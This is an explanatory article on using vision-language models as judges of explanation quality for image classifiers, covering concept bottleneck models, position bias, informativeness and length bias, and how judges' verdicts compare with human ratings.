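# Vision-language models as judges of explanation quality

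## Explanations, explainers and judges

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the name of a bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a person cannot tell why a photograph received its label by looking at the millions of numbers inside the network. Researchers in explainable AI build methods that supply a reason. Their many methods produce explanations that differ in form as well as content, and they need a way to tell which explanations are better. One way is to show a vision-language model (VLM) two explanations of the same image, ask which is better, and report how often each method wins.

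A VLM takes images and text as input and writes text. Many papers, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), use the longer name "multimodal large language model" for the same kind of system. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used VLMs as judges to test whether the explanations that come with their new image classifier were better than those that VLMs write.

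### One photograph, several explanations

A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker clinging to a tree trunk as "Red-headed Woodpecker". The photograph is typical of CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species on which researchers routinely test explanation methods. Such a method is meant to show why the classifier gave that label.

The easiest explanation to get is free text from a VLM. Shi and colleagues used the prompt "Why is this image categorized as", followed by the class name. For the woodpecker, the answer might mention a crimson head, a white belly, black wings with white patches, and the bird's grip on the bark. But because the prompt contains the label, the VLM is justifying an answer it was given, and its text may be unrelated to the classifier that made the decision.

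A concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives a more rigid kind of answer. This image classifier first scores a list of named concepts ("a red head", "a long beak") and then predicts the class from those scores alone, so its explanation is a ranked list of the concepts that counted most. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows the list for this same species. "A red head" comes first, and "NOT a rosy breast" appears further down, meaning that the absence of a rosy breast also contributed to the woodpecker prediction.

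To produce such a list, the network turns the photograph into one number per concept, called the concept's activation. The final layer has one weight for each pair of concept and class, and a concept's contribution to a class is its activation times that weight. A class's score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each concept's activations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training photographs, so a negative activation means "less of this than usual". In an invented example, if "a red head" has activation 2.5 and weight 0.8 for the woodpecker class, it contributes 2.0. If "a rosy breast" has activation −1.0 and weight −0.4, its absence contributes 0.4 because the two minus signs cancel. Their bird model has 211 concepts but only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class,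 so most contributions are zero and the rest fit in a small bar chart.

MM-CBM, the classifier that Shi and colleagues built, replaces the fixed weights with a second set of activations, computed from the class name, which measure how strongly each concept goes with the words "red-headed woodpecker". A concept's contribution is its image-side activation times its text-side activation, after some rescaling. MM-CBM also sets negative activations to zero before multiplying, so no contribution can be negative and a missing rosy breast could never appear in its list. In its standard setting, the class score is the sum of the five largest contributions, so a list of those five concepts includes everything that was added to produce the score.

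Heatmaps explain a label without words, by colouring the photograph according to how much each region mattered to the label. For the woodpecker, the heatmap would ideally highlight the head. LIME and SHAP are two well-known methods of estimating this importance. Oikarinen and colleagues object that such methods approximate the network only locally and are not always accurate, and that importance spread over pixels can leave a lot of interpretation to the viewer. A highlighted head, for example, does not show whether its colour, its shape or the beak led to the label.

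Researchers also describe single neurons, or features (directions that combine several neurons), with phrases such as "active on patches of red feathers". CLIP-Dissect, the method that Oikarinen and colleagues build on, scores how closely a neuron's activity over many images follows a given phrase; other methods generate free-form descriptions. These descriptions explain part of the network rather than a decision, so one helps explain the decision about the woodpecker photograph only if the neuron was active there and affected the outcome. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which a single phrase will not cover.

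### Explainer, judge and win rate

The *explainer* is the model or method that produces an explanation. The *judge* is the model that reads one or more explanations and returns a score or a choice. To express a *pairwise preference*, the judge picks one of two explanations of the same item. In *pointwise scoring*, it rates each explanation alone on a scale, such as 1 to 9. The researcher can then turn two ratings into a preference for the higher-rated explanation, or a tie if the ratings are equal. The *win rate* of a method is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses that method's explanation.

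Shi and colleagues had a VLM judge compare 5,000 pairs of explanations for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. Each pair had one explanation from MM-CBM and one from a second VLM. The judge answered the question "Which description has more informative visual concepts in this image?" MM-CBM won 4,433 comparisons (88.7%) against LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 3,292 (65.8%) against Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The two VLMs took turns as judge and explainer to guard against self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above what its quality warrants.

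### What "a good explanation" can mean

The question in that study is about *informativeness*, which is how much relevant detail an explanation gives, whether or not the detail is correct. People who call an explanation good may mean other things. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish three of them in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a paper about text models. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what caused the model's output. *Usefulness*, which they call actionability, is how much it helps someone decide or act. An explanation that has one of these four qualities may lack any of the others.

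Explanations differ in how much detail they give. A VLM's paragraph on the woodpecker may list the head, the belly, the wing patches, a chisel-shaped bill and yellow feet, while a CBM offers little more than "a red head". The VLM's paragraph is more informative even if the trunk hides the feet and the VLM made up their colour. The CBM's shorter explanation may still be a complete and true account of what determined the classifier's prediction. Plausibility also varies with the reader, since a novice will accept the yellow feet that an ornithologist will reject. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about doctors and lay readers of a medical explanation, and want researchers to consider the reader's expertise when they collect and assess plausibility judgments.

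The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is harder to see, because it doesn't show in the photograph or the explanation. In a CBM, the listed contributions add up exactly to the final score, but a concept score labelled "white wing patch" may have nothing to do with wings. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies two possible causes: the model may detect the concept inaccurately, or the concept's score may carry extra information about the class, which researchers call leakage. Shi and colleagues themselves point out that in an ordinary CBM with enough concepts, even a randomly initialised concept layer can support accurate predictions. The list of contributions would then look the same even though the concept names meant nothing.

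Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens with birds in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The usual training labels for CUB come from a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a red-headed woodpecker has the same concept labels, even if the wing is out of view. A model that recognises the species can therefore get all its concepts right without detecting most of them. When they built models that compute each concept score from a small patch of the photograph, they found scores for body, wing and tail concepts that were computed from the bird's head. So "white wing patch" could rank high in the woodpecker's list, be true of the bird and seem right to a birdwatcher, even though the model computed its score from the red head.

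Free-text explanations are less constrained than a concept list, which at least takes part in the computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model generates a reason for its own answer by the same process that generated the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. They also cite studies in which people found such reasons persuasive when the answer was wrong. Their argument concerns models explaining their own answers. In the woodpecker case, the explanation is even further removed from the original decision, because the VLM is explaining a label it did not choose.

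An explanation can also be faithful but look wrong. Suppose the heatmap for the woodpecker highlights the bark and not the bird, because the classifier learned that this species turns up on tree trunks. A birdwatcher would rightly call that a bad reason, but the heatmap may correctly show what the classifier used. For an engineer deciding whether to trust the classifier on birds in flight, it is probably the most useful explanation. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, give a similar example of a heatmap that highlights a dog to explain the label "cat", which is clear but not plausible. They concluded that one rating was not enough and asked their annotators six questions, including whether the explanation matched the annotator's own reason for the class, whether it deserved trust, and whether it was easy to understand.

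Researchers can only find out whether an explanation helps people by giving it to people with a task. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 participants, some sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent, others sorting photographs of two similar sparrow species. Some had no help, some saw the model's label, some saw the label with six concepts, and some could also change the concepts and see how the prediction changed. Across the two studies, concepts improved accuracy only when people found the task difficult, recognised the concepts easily, and interacted with the model. In the email study, participants who saw the concepts were right 83% of the time and those who saw only the label 81%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The concepts did help on the emails that the model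 got wrong, where people who could see but not change them scored 68%, against 55% with the label alone.

### Why researchers turned to model judges

Studies with people are slow, and Kazmierczak and colleagues describe them as very costly, hard to reproduce, and often unfeasible where the task needs trained users, as in medicine. For their own dataset, 24 annotators gave about 633,000 ratings of explanations, roughly 26,000 each, under a protocol that a psychologist helped to design. They then trained a small network on these ratings to predict how people would rate new explanations. A VLM judge needs only a prompt and no such training, so large comparisons are inexpensive. Shi and colleagues showed their human participants 100 images per method and their model judges 5,000 pairs.

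Besides cost, another reason to use a judge is that explanations, unlike the outputs of many machine learning tasks, have no answer key that fits every method. The CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues explains the woodpecker with a vocabulary of 211 concepts proposed by the language model GPT-3. For the same birds, MM-CBM uses 370 concepts from a later model, and the standard human labels for CUB cover 112. A concept that one method ranks first may be missing from another's vocabulary, and a free-text reason or a heatmap has no vocabulary at all. Even a single method's vocabulary changes between runs. Shi and colleagues generated the vocabulary for another image collection five times and found an average overlap in meaning of 0.48 between pairs of runs, where 1 means identical. Human labels are also inconsistent. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels for CUB contradict the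 person who annotated the individual photograph in roughly one case in five. A judge that compares two explanations alongside the image avoids these problems because it needs neither a shared vocabulary nor a list of correct concepts.

The practice came from the evaluation of chatbots, where open-ended answers pose the same problem. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies VLM judges to CBM explanations, traces it to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. That paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It showed that strong language models could approximate human pairwise preferences. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) then tested VLMs in the same role.

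## From prompt to verdict, and how often it matches people's

A researcher puts a photograph and some text into a prompt, the VLM writes a reply, and a short program extracts the verdict, a choice or a score, from the reply. Decisions at each step can change which explanation wins, so a study that compares a judge with people tests a particular prompt and scoring rule as well as a particular model.

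### What goes into the prompt

In CBX-Bench, their benchmark for CBM explanations, Karadag and colleagues tell the VLM to act as an expert evaluator and give it a short explanation of how a CBM works. They then supply the photograph, its true class, the class that the CBM predicted, and up to five concepts that contributed most to the prediction, each with a weight that shows its share of the total. The VLM replies with a one- or two-sentence reason and a score.

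With this information, a judge can check whether the woodpecker's head is red and use what it has learned about birds to decide whether a red head is a good reason for the label. It can't check whether the number that the CBM labels "a red head" changes with the colour of the head, because that would require other photographs or access to the network. The prompt nevertheless lists "concept faithfulness" as one of four criteria, alongside relevance, diversity and support for the predicted class. It defines this as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", so the judge rates plausibility rather than faithfulness.

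The same thing happens outside image classification. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate SHAP, LIME and other explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data on eight qualities, including faithfulness. The judge received a description of the task and the model, the prediction, some of the input values and the explanation. It could not run the model, so a high faithfulness score means only that the explanation looks faithful.

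Leaving information out of the prompt can also change the verdict. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VisionQ*, took comparison figures from computer vision papers and asked VLMs which of two to four outputs, such as depth maps or edited photographs, was best on a named criterion. The standard prompt left out the original image that the methods had worked from. Adding it made four of the six judges tested this way more accurate, by 4.9 to 9.8 percentage points. A fifth gained 5.9 points, which was within the margin of error, and the smallest model lost 8.8.

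The simplest question for a judge is which explanation is better overall. A researcher can instead name a criterion, as in the MM-CBM study, where judges chose the description with more informative visual concepts. A rubric adds a description of what each score means. In CBX-Bench, a 1 means the concepts are mostly irrelevant, absent or misleading, and a 9 means a domain expert would find the explanation convincing. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also tell the judge to take the point of view of a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.

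### From reply to verdict

In a pairwise prompt, the judge picks a winner, and the researcher decides whether it may also call a tie. When Karadag and colleagues tried this format, they allowed "equally good" and "equally bad" as answers and told the judge that a small advantage was not enough for a win.

When a program turns two pointwise scores into a preference, it ignores the size of the difference. On a scale of 1 to 9, a 9 against a 2 counts the same as a 7 against a 6. A coarser scale leads to more ties because explanations of slightly different quality get the same score. Pointwise scoring needs fewer calls to the model when there are many methods. Five methods need five ratings per photograph, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons, or twenty if each pair is shown in both orders. A researcher can also add a sixth method later without running the others again, which is one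 reason Karadag and colleagues chose pointwise scoring for a public benchmark.

### Position bias

A pairwise judge may choose an option because of its position in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of explanations. It really prefers method A in 35 pairs and method B in another 35, and it picks whichever comes first in the other 30. A wins 65% of the comparisons if it is always listed first, but only 35% if it is always listed second. The standard check is to run every pair in both orders. A then averages 50%, and the 30 pairs whose verdicts flip show how much the order mattered. Shuffling the order at random would also bring A to about 50%, but the researcher couldn't see that the order had decided 30 of the verdicts.

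The researcher can count the flipped pairs as ties or as half a win for each method. Dropping them is riskier, because the remaining pairs are the easier ones.

Karadag and colleagues ran this check on five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Swapping the two CBM explanations changed 17.2% of verdicts for Qwen3.5-9B, the least affected model, and 33.2% for Gemma4-E2B, the most affected. They decided that pairwise prompting was too unstable for their benchmark.

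Vu and colleagues rotated the options through every position. Their smallest judge, Gemma-4-E4B, chose the same output each time on only 20.4% of questions, and their best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 64.7%. Random guessing would give 13.8%. Three of the six judges leaned towards the last option. The other three, all Gemma models, picked it about as often as chance predicts, so their choices were erratic rather than driven by a favourite position. Yet for all six judges, accuracy averaged over the orders was within 4 points of accuracy in the original order, even though each judge changed its choice on more than a third of questions.

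Order effects can also be reduced. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B on a larger set of questions, showing it each one with the options in every rotation, and its accuracy on papers it had not seen rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Fine-tuning without the rotations added only 2.0 points. They got almost the same improvement as fine-tuning with rotations by running the original model on every rotation and averaging the probabilities it gave to each output. This required no training but took 2.8 calls per question instead of one.

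### Errors that judges miss

Pointwise scoring has no order to swap, so a judge that uses it cannot fail this check, but its scores can still be wrong. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested for this by deliberately adding errors to good answers. They had Gemini models answer 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for generating images, then introduce errors of 40 kinds, such as a wrong colour, an object that is not in the picture or a missing detail. People reviewed the altered answers and separated real errors from harmless changes such as paraphrases. The resulting set has more than 4,000 items on which a good judge should prefer the original to the damaged version.

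Four large VLMs served as judges. On written answers about images, which are the closest to explanations, pointwise judges gave the damaged answer the same score as the original in 24.6% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Pairwise judges, which saw both versions in both orders, failed to pick the original in 11.6% to 22.8% of cases. Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is the most reliable format.

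Pointwise scoring did better, however, on harmless changes, where a judge should treat the two answers as equal. Pointwise scores stayed the same in 25.8% to 50.0% of cases, while pairwise verdicts were unaffected in only 12.0% to 22.5%. Pairwise comparison seems to make judges more sensitive to every difference, whether or not it matters. This is useful for finding a false detail, but two explanations of a photograph are often about equally good, and a pairwise judge will tend to pick a winner anyway.

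The test pairs were also easier than real ones in one respect. The damaged answer was a copy of the original with one error in it, so a pairwise judge only had to notice what had changed. In contrast, a CBM's concept list and a VLM's paragraph share almost no words. Khan and colleagues also had judges score answers using a correct answer as a reference. Replacing that reference with a paraphrase raised the share of missed errors in written answers from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen3.5-397B, which hints that wording matters.

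They also varied the instructions. Pointwise judges missed fewer errors when asked to score several named aspects of an answer separately than when given a bare prompt. Part of this gain comes from the counting method, since an error counted as detected if any one relevant score changed. A general rubric alone made pointwise judges slightly worse at finding errors in written answers. Some judges described an error in their written reason but did not lower the score, which happened more often in pointwise scoring.

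Khan and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise comparison, which Karadag and colleagues rejected. Khan and colleagues tested some of the strongest models available in early 2026 and ran each comparison in both orders, while Karadag and colleagues tested small models, which are more likely to change their answer when the order changes. Karadag and colleagues also don't report how often their pairwise verdicts agreed with people's, so their results cannot show that pairwise comparison would have been less accurate if they had averaged over both orders.

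### Whether judges follow the criterion

Computer vision researchers usually state in their papers which output in a figure is best and in what respect. Vu and colleagues used these statements as the correct answers for 309 questions from 109 papers. The best of their 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched these answers on 68.6% of questions, against 32.2% by chance. Choosing the output that scored highest on an automatic measure of image quality matched at most 41.7%.

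The authors are not neutral, since the output they call best always comes from their own method or a variant of it. Vu and colleagues therefore had two people answer 126 of the questions without knowing which method produced which output. On the 88 questions both people answered, one chose the authors' preferred output 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, and they agreed with each other 70.5% of the time. The best judge agreed with the authors about as often as a person did.

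Vu and colleagues then removed the criterion and asked only which output was better overall. Six judges lost between 1.6 and 8.7 points of accuracy, keeping 86% to 97% of what they had before. When blank tiles replaced the images, their accuracy fell to about chance. The judges clearly used the images, but the named criterion made little difference to their choices.

This doesn't prove that they ignored it. Authors pick figures in which their own method does well, and the output with the sharpest edges may also be the best overall, so both questions would have the same answer. Vu and colleagues point out that a stricter test would need outputs that rank differently on two criteria, so that the correct answer changes with the question. Until someone runs such a test on explanations, a method judged to have "more informative visual concepts" may be winning partly on general appeal.

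Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. On 10 of the 309 questions, none of the 21 judges chose the authors' winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same other output. The authors may have been wrong on some of these, since human raters sometimes sided with the judges. But on nine of the 47 questions where both raters agreed with the authors, Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose a different output.

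### People's preferences among concept explanations

Karadag and colleagues made the most direct comparison between model and human judgments of explanations themselves. They took 100 photographs each from CUB, a 100-class version of ImageNet, and Places365, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. Three CBMs explained every photograph: the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues and two later ones, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite. This gave three pairs of explanations per photograph, or 900 pairs in total. Three people, mostly students, judged each pair, for 2,700 judgments in total. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad, both of which counted as ties.

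People often disagreed. All three annotators gave the same answer in 283 comparisons (31.4%), two of the three agreed in 508, and each gave a different answer in 109. Two annotators picked at random would agree 50.3% of the time, since every pair agrees when the answer is unanimous and one pair in three agrees when the split is two to one. A majority favoured one of the explanations in 619 comparisons and called a tie in 172.

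The five small models that had proved sensitive to order then scored each explanation separately on a scale of 1 to 9. Karadag and colleagues combined the scores by majority vote and by total. For the majority vote, each model's two scores counted as one vote for either explanation or for a tie. For the totals, they added up the five scores for each explanation, and the higher total won. Where people had a clear preference, the totals matched it in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.5% for the majority vote and between 45.5% and 63.3% for single models. A random ranking without ties would match 50%. Where people were unanimous, the totals matched them 83.3% of the time.

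These percentages cover fewer comparisons than the size of the study suggests. The published figures are consistent with 297 comparisons, from the 99 photographs on which people agreed on a winner in all three pairs. The 83.3% for unanimous preferences is consistent with 20 correct verdicts out of 24, from eight photographs, so one more mistake would have lowered it by about four points. Karadag and colleagues also chose their final method after comparing 21 combinations of models, scales and voting rules on these same human judgments, and a method chosen this way usually does a little worse on new data.

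They then ranked five CBMs with this method. CaBM came first on both birds and ImageNet, and V2C-CBM came last, although it was the most accurate of the five at classifying the ImageNet photographs. Neither model was in the human study, so the ranking depends on the judges being just as good at rating explanations from models on which nobody had checked them.

### How ties affect the result

Adding up the scores beats a majority vote by 19.2 points, even though both use the same scores. Much of the difference comes from ties, because a majority vote produces many more of them. When the test includes only comparisons where people had a clear preference, every tie counts as a mistake. Suppose five models give one explanation scores of 7, 6, 7, 5 and 6 and the other 6, 6, 7, 5 and 5. Two models vote for the first explanation and three vote for a tie, so the majority verdict is a tie. The totals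 are 31 and 29, so the first explanation wins when the scores are added up.

Karadag and colleagues also report results that include the comparisons where people saw a tie. The difference then shrinks on all three of the scales they tried:

| Scale | Clear preferences: vote | Clear preferences: total | Difference | Ties included: vote | Ties included: total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
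| 1–5 | 48.5% | 67.3% | 18.8 | 54.1% | 55.1% | 1.0 |
| 1–7 | 50.5% | 67.3% | 16.8 | 54.7% | 54.9% | 0.2 |
| 1–9 | 51.5% | 70.7% | 19.2 | 51.4% | 56.9% | 5.5 |

On the two coarser scales, the advantage of adding up the scores almost disappears. On the 1–9 scale, it falls by 13.7 points, or about 70%. The remaining 5.5 points may be a real benefit of counting how strongly each model prefers an explanation as well as which one it prefers.

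The larger set appears to contain 603 comparisons from 201 photographs. Removing the 297 with clear preferences leaves 306, all from photographs where people called at least one tie. On those, the majority vote matched people 51.3% of the time and the totals 43.5%. The totals therefore do better than the majority vote when people have clear preferences, but worse when people often see no difference, because two totals of five scores are rarely equal. With ties included, the totals fell slightly behind the best single model, Qwen3.5-9B, which matched people in 57.5% of comparisons.

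The weakest single model's 45.5% also looks worse than it is next to the 50% for a random ranking, because the model often produces ties, which a random ranking never does.

### Which qualities judges track

A single figure for agreement can hide large differences between qualities. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.693 between their judge's ratings and people's. This measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for nine qualities, and these differ widely.

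Four VLMs classified photographs using a few labelled examples and explained each answer in one of four formats: ordinary prose, a list of visual features, if-then rules about features, or axioms in a formal logic. A fifth model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on each quality. Three researchers then scored 192 of the explanations using the same rubrics, with two researchers scoring each explanation. The first column of figures compares the judge's scores with the average of the two human scores. The second compares the judge's scores with those of a Qwen model, also acting as a judge, on a larger set of explanations.

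| Quality | What it asks | Judge and people | Judge and second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual groundedness | Does the explanation mention all the important things in the image? | 0.741 | 0.456 |
| Comprehensibility | Can a non-expert read it? | 0.732 | 0.691 |
| Instruction following | Does it keep to the required format? | 0.729 | 0.246 |
| Local discriminativeness | Does it name features that separate this class from the others? | 0.656 | 0.536 |
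| Logical coherence | Do the sentences form a valid argument? | 0.624 | 0.411 |
| Specificity | Does it give precise details of this image? | 0.607 | 0.549 |
| Conciseness | Does it leave out what is unnecessary? | 0.498 | 0.445 |
| Hallucination free | Can every claim be checked in the image? | 0.376 | 0.339 |
| Concept counting | Do the numbers of things match the image? | 0.234 | 0.169 |

The judge's ratings matched people's best on how much of the image an explanation covers, how easy it is to read, and whether it keeps to the format. They matched less well on how specific it is and whether it gives features that separate the classes, and worst on whether its claims and numbers are correct. So if two explanations of the woodpecker are compared, the judge is better at detecting that one mentions more of the bird than that one gives a made-up colour for its feet.

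Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low figures for hallucination and conciseness to a lack of variation, since most explanations scored close to 5 on both. That is statistically reasonable, but the judge is still little help to a researcher who wants to know which of two mostly accurate explanations contains a false detail. The judge also saw only the photograph to be classified, not the labelled examples the explainer had seen. When the Qwen judge scored the same explanations with and without those examples, its two sets of hallucination scores correlated at only 0.427.

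They also report a more lenient measure, which gives 1 point when judge and person choose the same score, 0.75 when their scores are one apart and 0 otherwise. Conciseness has the highest result at 0.92, while local discriminativeness gets 0.64, the reverse of their order in the table. The judge's average conciseness score was between 4.81 and 4.97 in every format, so a program that always answered 5 would have done about as well. The rank correlation is the better guide for anyone using a judge to choose between explanations.

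Even the high correlations may overstate how well the judge agrees with people. The sample mixes all four formats, and the judge scored the logical axioms at least half a point below the other formats on each of the six qualities with a correlation above 0.6. On the other three qualities, the axioms scored about the same as the rest. Some of the agreement may come from the judge and people both marking down the axioms, which is easier than ranking two explanations in ordinary prose. The lenient measure was 0.75 for prose and 0.84 for the if-then rules, which is at least consistent with this.

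As part of PASTA, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a small network on people's ratings of explanations, instead of asking a VLM for its opinion. A pretrained VLM turns each explanation into a list of numbers, from either the heatmap laid over the photograph or the concepts written out as a sentence, and the network predicts a rating from those numbers. The researchers tested the network on photographs and explanation methods that it had not seen in training, and compared its predictions with the most common rating among five annotators.

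The network's correlation was about 0.50 on whether the explanation matched the annotator's own reason for the class and on whether it deserved trust. It was never above 0.25 on the other four questions, which covered how easy the explanation was to understand and how much it changed when the photograph changed. Individual annotators had correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 with the most common rating, though their own ratings helped determine it. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that the network did worse on the four questions because they were more subjective and their ratings varied less. Subjectivity can't be the whole reason, because individual annotators reached 0.85 on one of the two questions about altered photographs, while the network reached about 0.2.

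Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the predicted rating to adjust heatmaps from a method called RISE. For one photograph labelled "home or hotel", maximizing the rating raised it from 4.13 to 4.32, but a standard measure of the heatmap's faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033, and the heatmap highlighted areas unrelated to the prediction. In a second example, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness barely changed.

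## What judges reward when asked for the more informative explanation

A detailed explanation is better than a plain one only if the details are true. The assessments of the judge that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues tested matched people's more closely on how much an explanation covered than on whether it was correct, so the judge may rate a detailed explanation with errors above a plainer one without them.

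The judges in the MM-CBM study were asked only to choose the description with "more informative visual concepts", so a judge that picked the more detailed text was following its instructions. Favoring detail could be a mistake if the prompt also listed accuracy among the criteria.

### When the more detailed answer is wrong

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this second case on answers to questions about images. They call an answer informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply "by adding explanations, facts, context, or examples". One example uses a photograph of a bench and a question about the name of the park. One answer says that the photograph doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People chose the first answer and the VLM judge chose the second. Yet when asked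 the question directly, the same VLM replied that the image gave no clue to the name, so it could detect that the name was missing but didn't use this when judging. Zou and colleagues show several such examples but don't measure how common they are.

They measured the broader pattern on two collections of paired answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They used 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, a harder set that includes questions designed to provoke made-up details. They first asked GPT-4o to choose the more informative answer in each pair, judging by helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail and ignoring correctness. GPT-4o was given the question and both answers but not the image, so it couldn't check the details against the photograph. People who did the same task on 100 pairs from each collection agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them.

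In about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people had preferred the more informative answer. In the other 32% they had preferred the less informative one, and Zou and colleagues take this to mean that the extra detail was wrong or unsupported. They then compared each judge's accuracy on the two groups:

| Judge | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Gap |
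|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

Zou and colleagues call this gap *informativeness bias*. They give its range as 40.6 to 59.0 points, although Phi-4 falls below that range and LLaVA-1.6-34B is just above it, at 60.2. On the second group of pairs, every judge in the table did worse than chance.

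GPT-4o's figures also show how little correctness affected its choice. It picked the more informative answer in 85.3% of pairs when people also preferred it, and in 73.7% when they didn't. Its overall accuracy of 66.5% hides this because the first kind of pair is twice as common. A program that always picked the more informative answer would match people on about 68% of pairs, slightly more than the 67.6% of Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the eight judges. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two groups, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%.

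The human choices are an imperfect standard. Zou and colleagues found errors in them, which they corrected by hand before the tests, and people sometimes prefer a shorter answer simply because it is shorter. The usual instructions also partly encourage the bias, because they list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria, and Zou and colleagues count the last four as aspects of informativeness. But the people used the same criteria and gave accuracy more weight than the judges did.

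### How much the image adds

Zou and colleagues measured how much judges use the image with the *Image Reliance Score*, which is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. GPT-4o matched people on 66.5% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs with the image and 65.5% without, a score of 1.0. The six judges tested this way scored between −1.0 and 2.9 on that collection and between 1.9 and 4.0 on VL-RewardBench.

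This looks very different from the result of Vu and colleagues, whose judges fell to about chance when blank tiles replaced the images. The options in that study were themselves pictures, so the judges had nothing left to compare. When the options are written answers, the text alone may be enough to identify the better one in most pairs, so a low score doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. The score was higher on pairs where the more informative answer was the worse one, and removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. The judges therefore did use the image, but it often wasn't enough to outweigh their preference for the more detailed text.

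Both judges in the MM-CBM study, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, are smaller versions of models that Zou and colleagues tested. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B agreed with people on only 56.2% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and 44.8% of the VL-RewardBench pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A preference for detail could have helped whichever side's explanations seemed more detailed in the MM-CBM comparisons.

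### Detail and length

More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge might just favor long answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, compared with an informativeness bias of 59.0. Gemini-2.5-Flash's length bias was 9.9, compared with 40.6 for informativeness.

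They also tried to control for length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or rewording its content, and kept only the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B, and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Length seems to account for between a sixth and two-fifths of the bias. Its real share may be larger, since padding can make an answer worse, and a judge that rejects a correct but repetitive answer may be reacting to the repetition.

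Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, changed length in the other direction, by asking for shorter texts. They collected photographs and members' critiques from an online forum where photographers ask for criticism, and had VLMs critique the same photographs. Like explanations, critiques have no single correct version. For 100 photographs and six VLMs, four judges each saw the photograph, the photographer's post, and one human and one model critique in random order, and chose the critique that would be more useful to the photographer.

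The human critiques averaged 54 words, while the six VLMs averaged between 101 and 129 when asked for 50 to 150. When the limit was 30 to 60 words, all four judges chose the VLM critiques less often. The published average drops are 18.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 12.4 for GPT-5.5, 7.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures match the detailed results for five of the six VLMs, excluding Kimi-K2.6. Including it changes the drops to 17.7, 11.7, 9.8 and 7.3 points, respectively.

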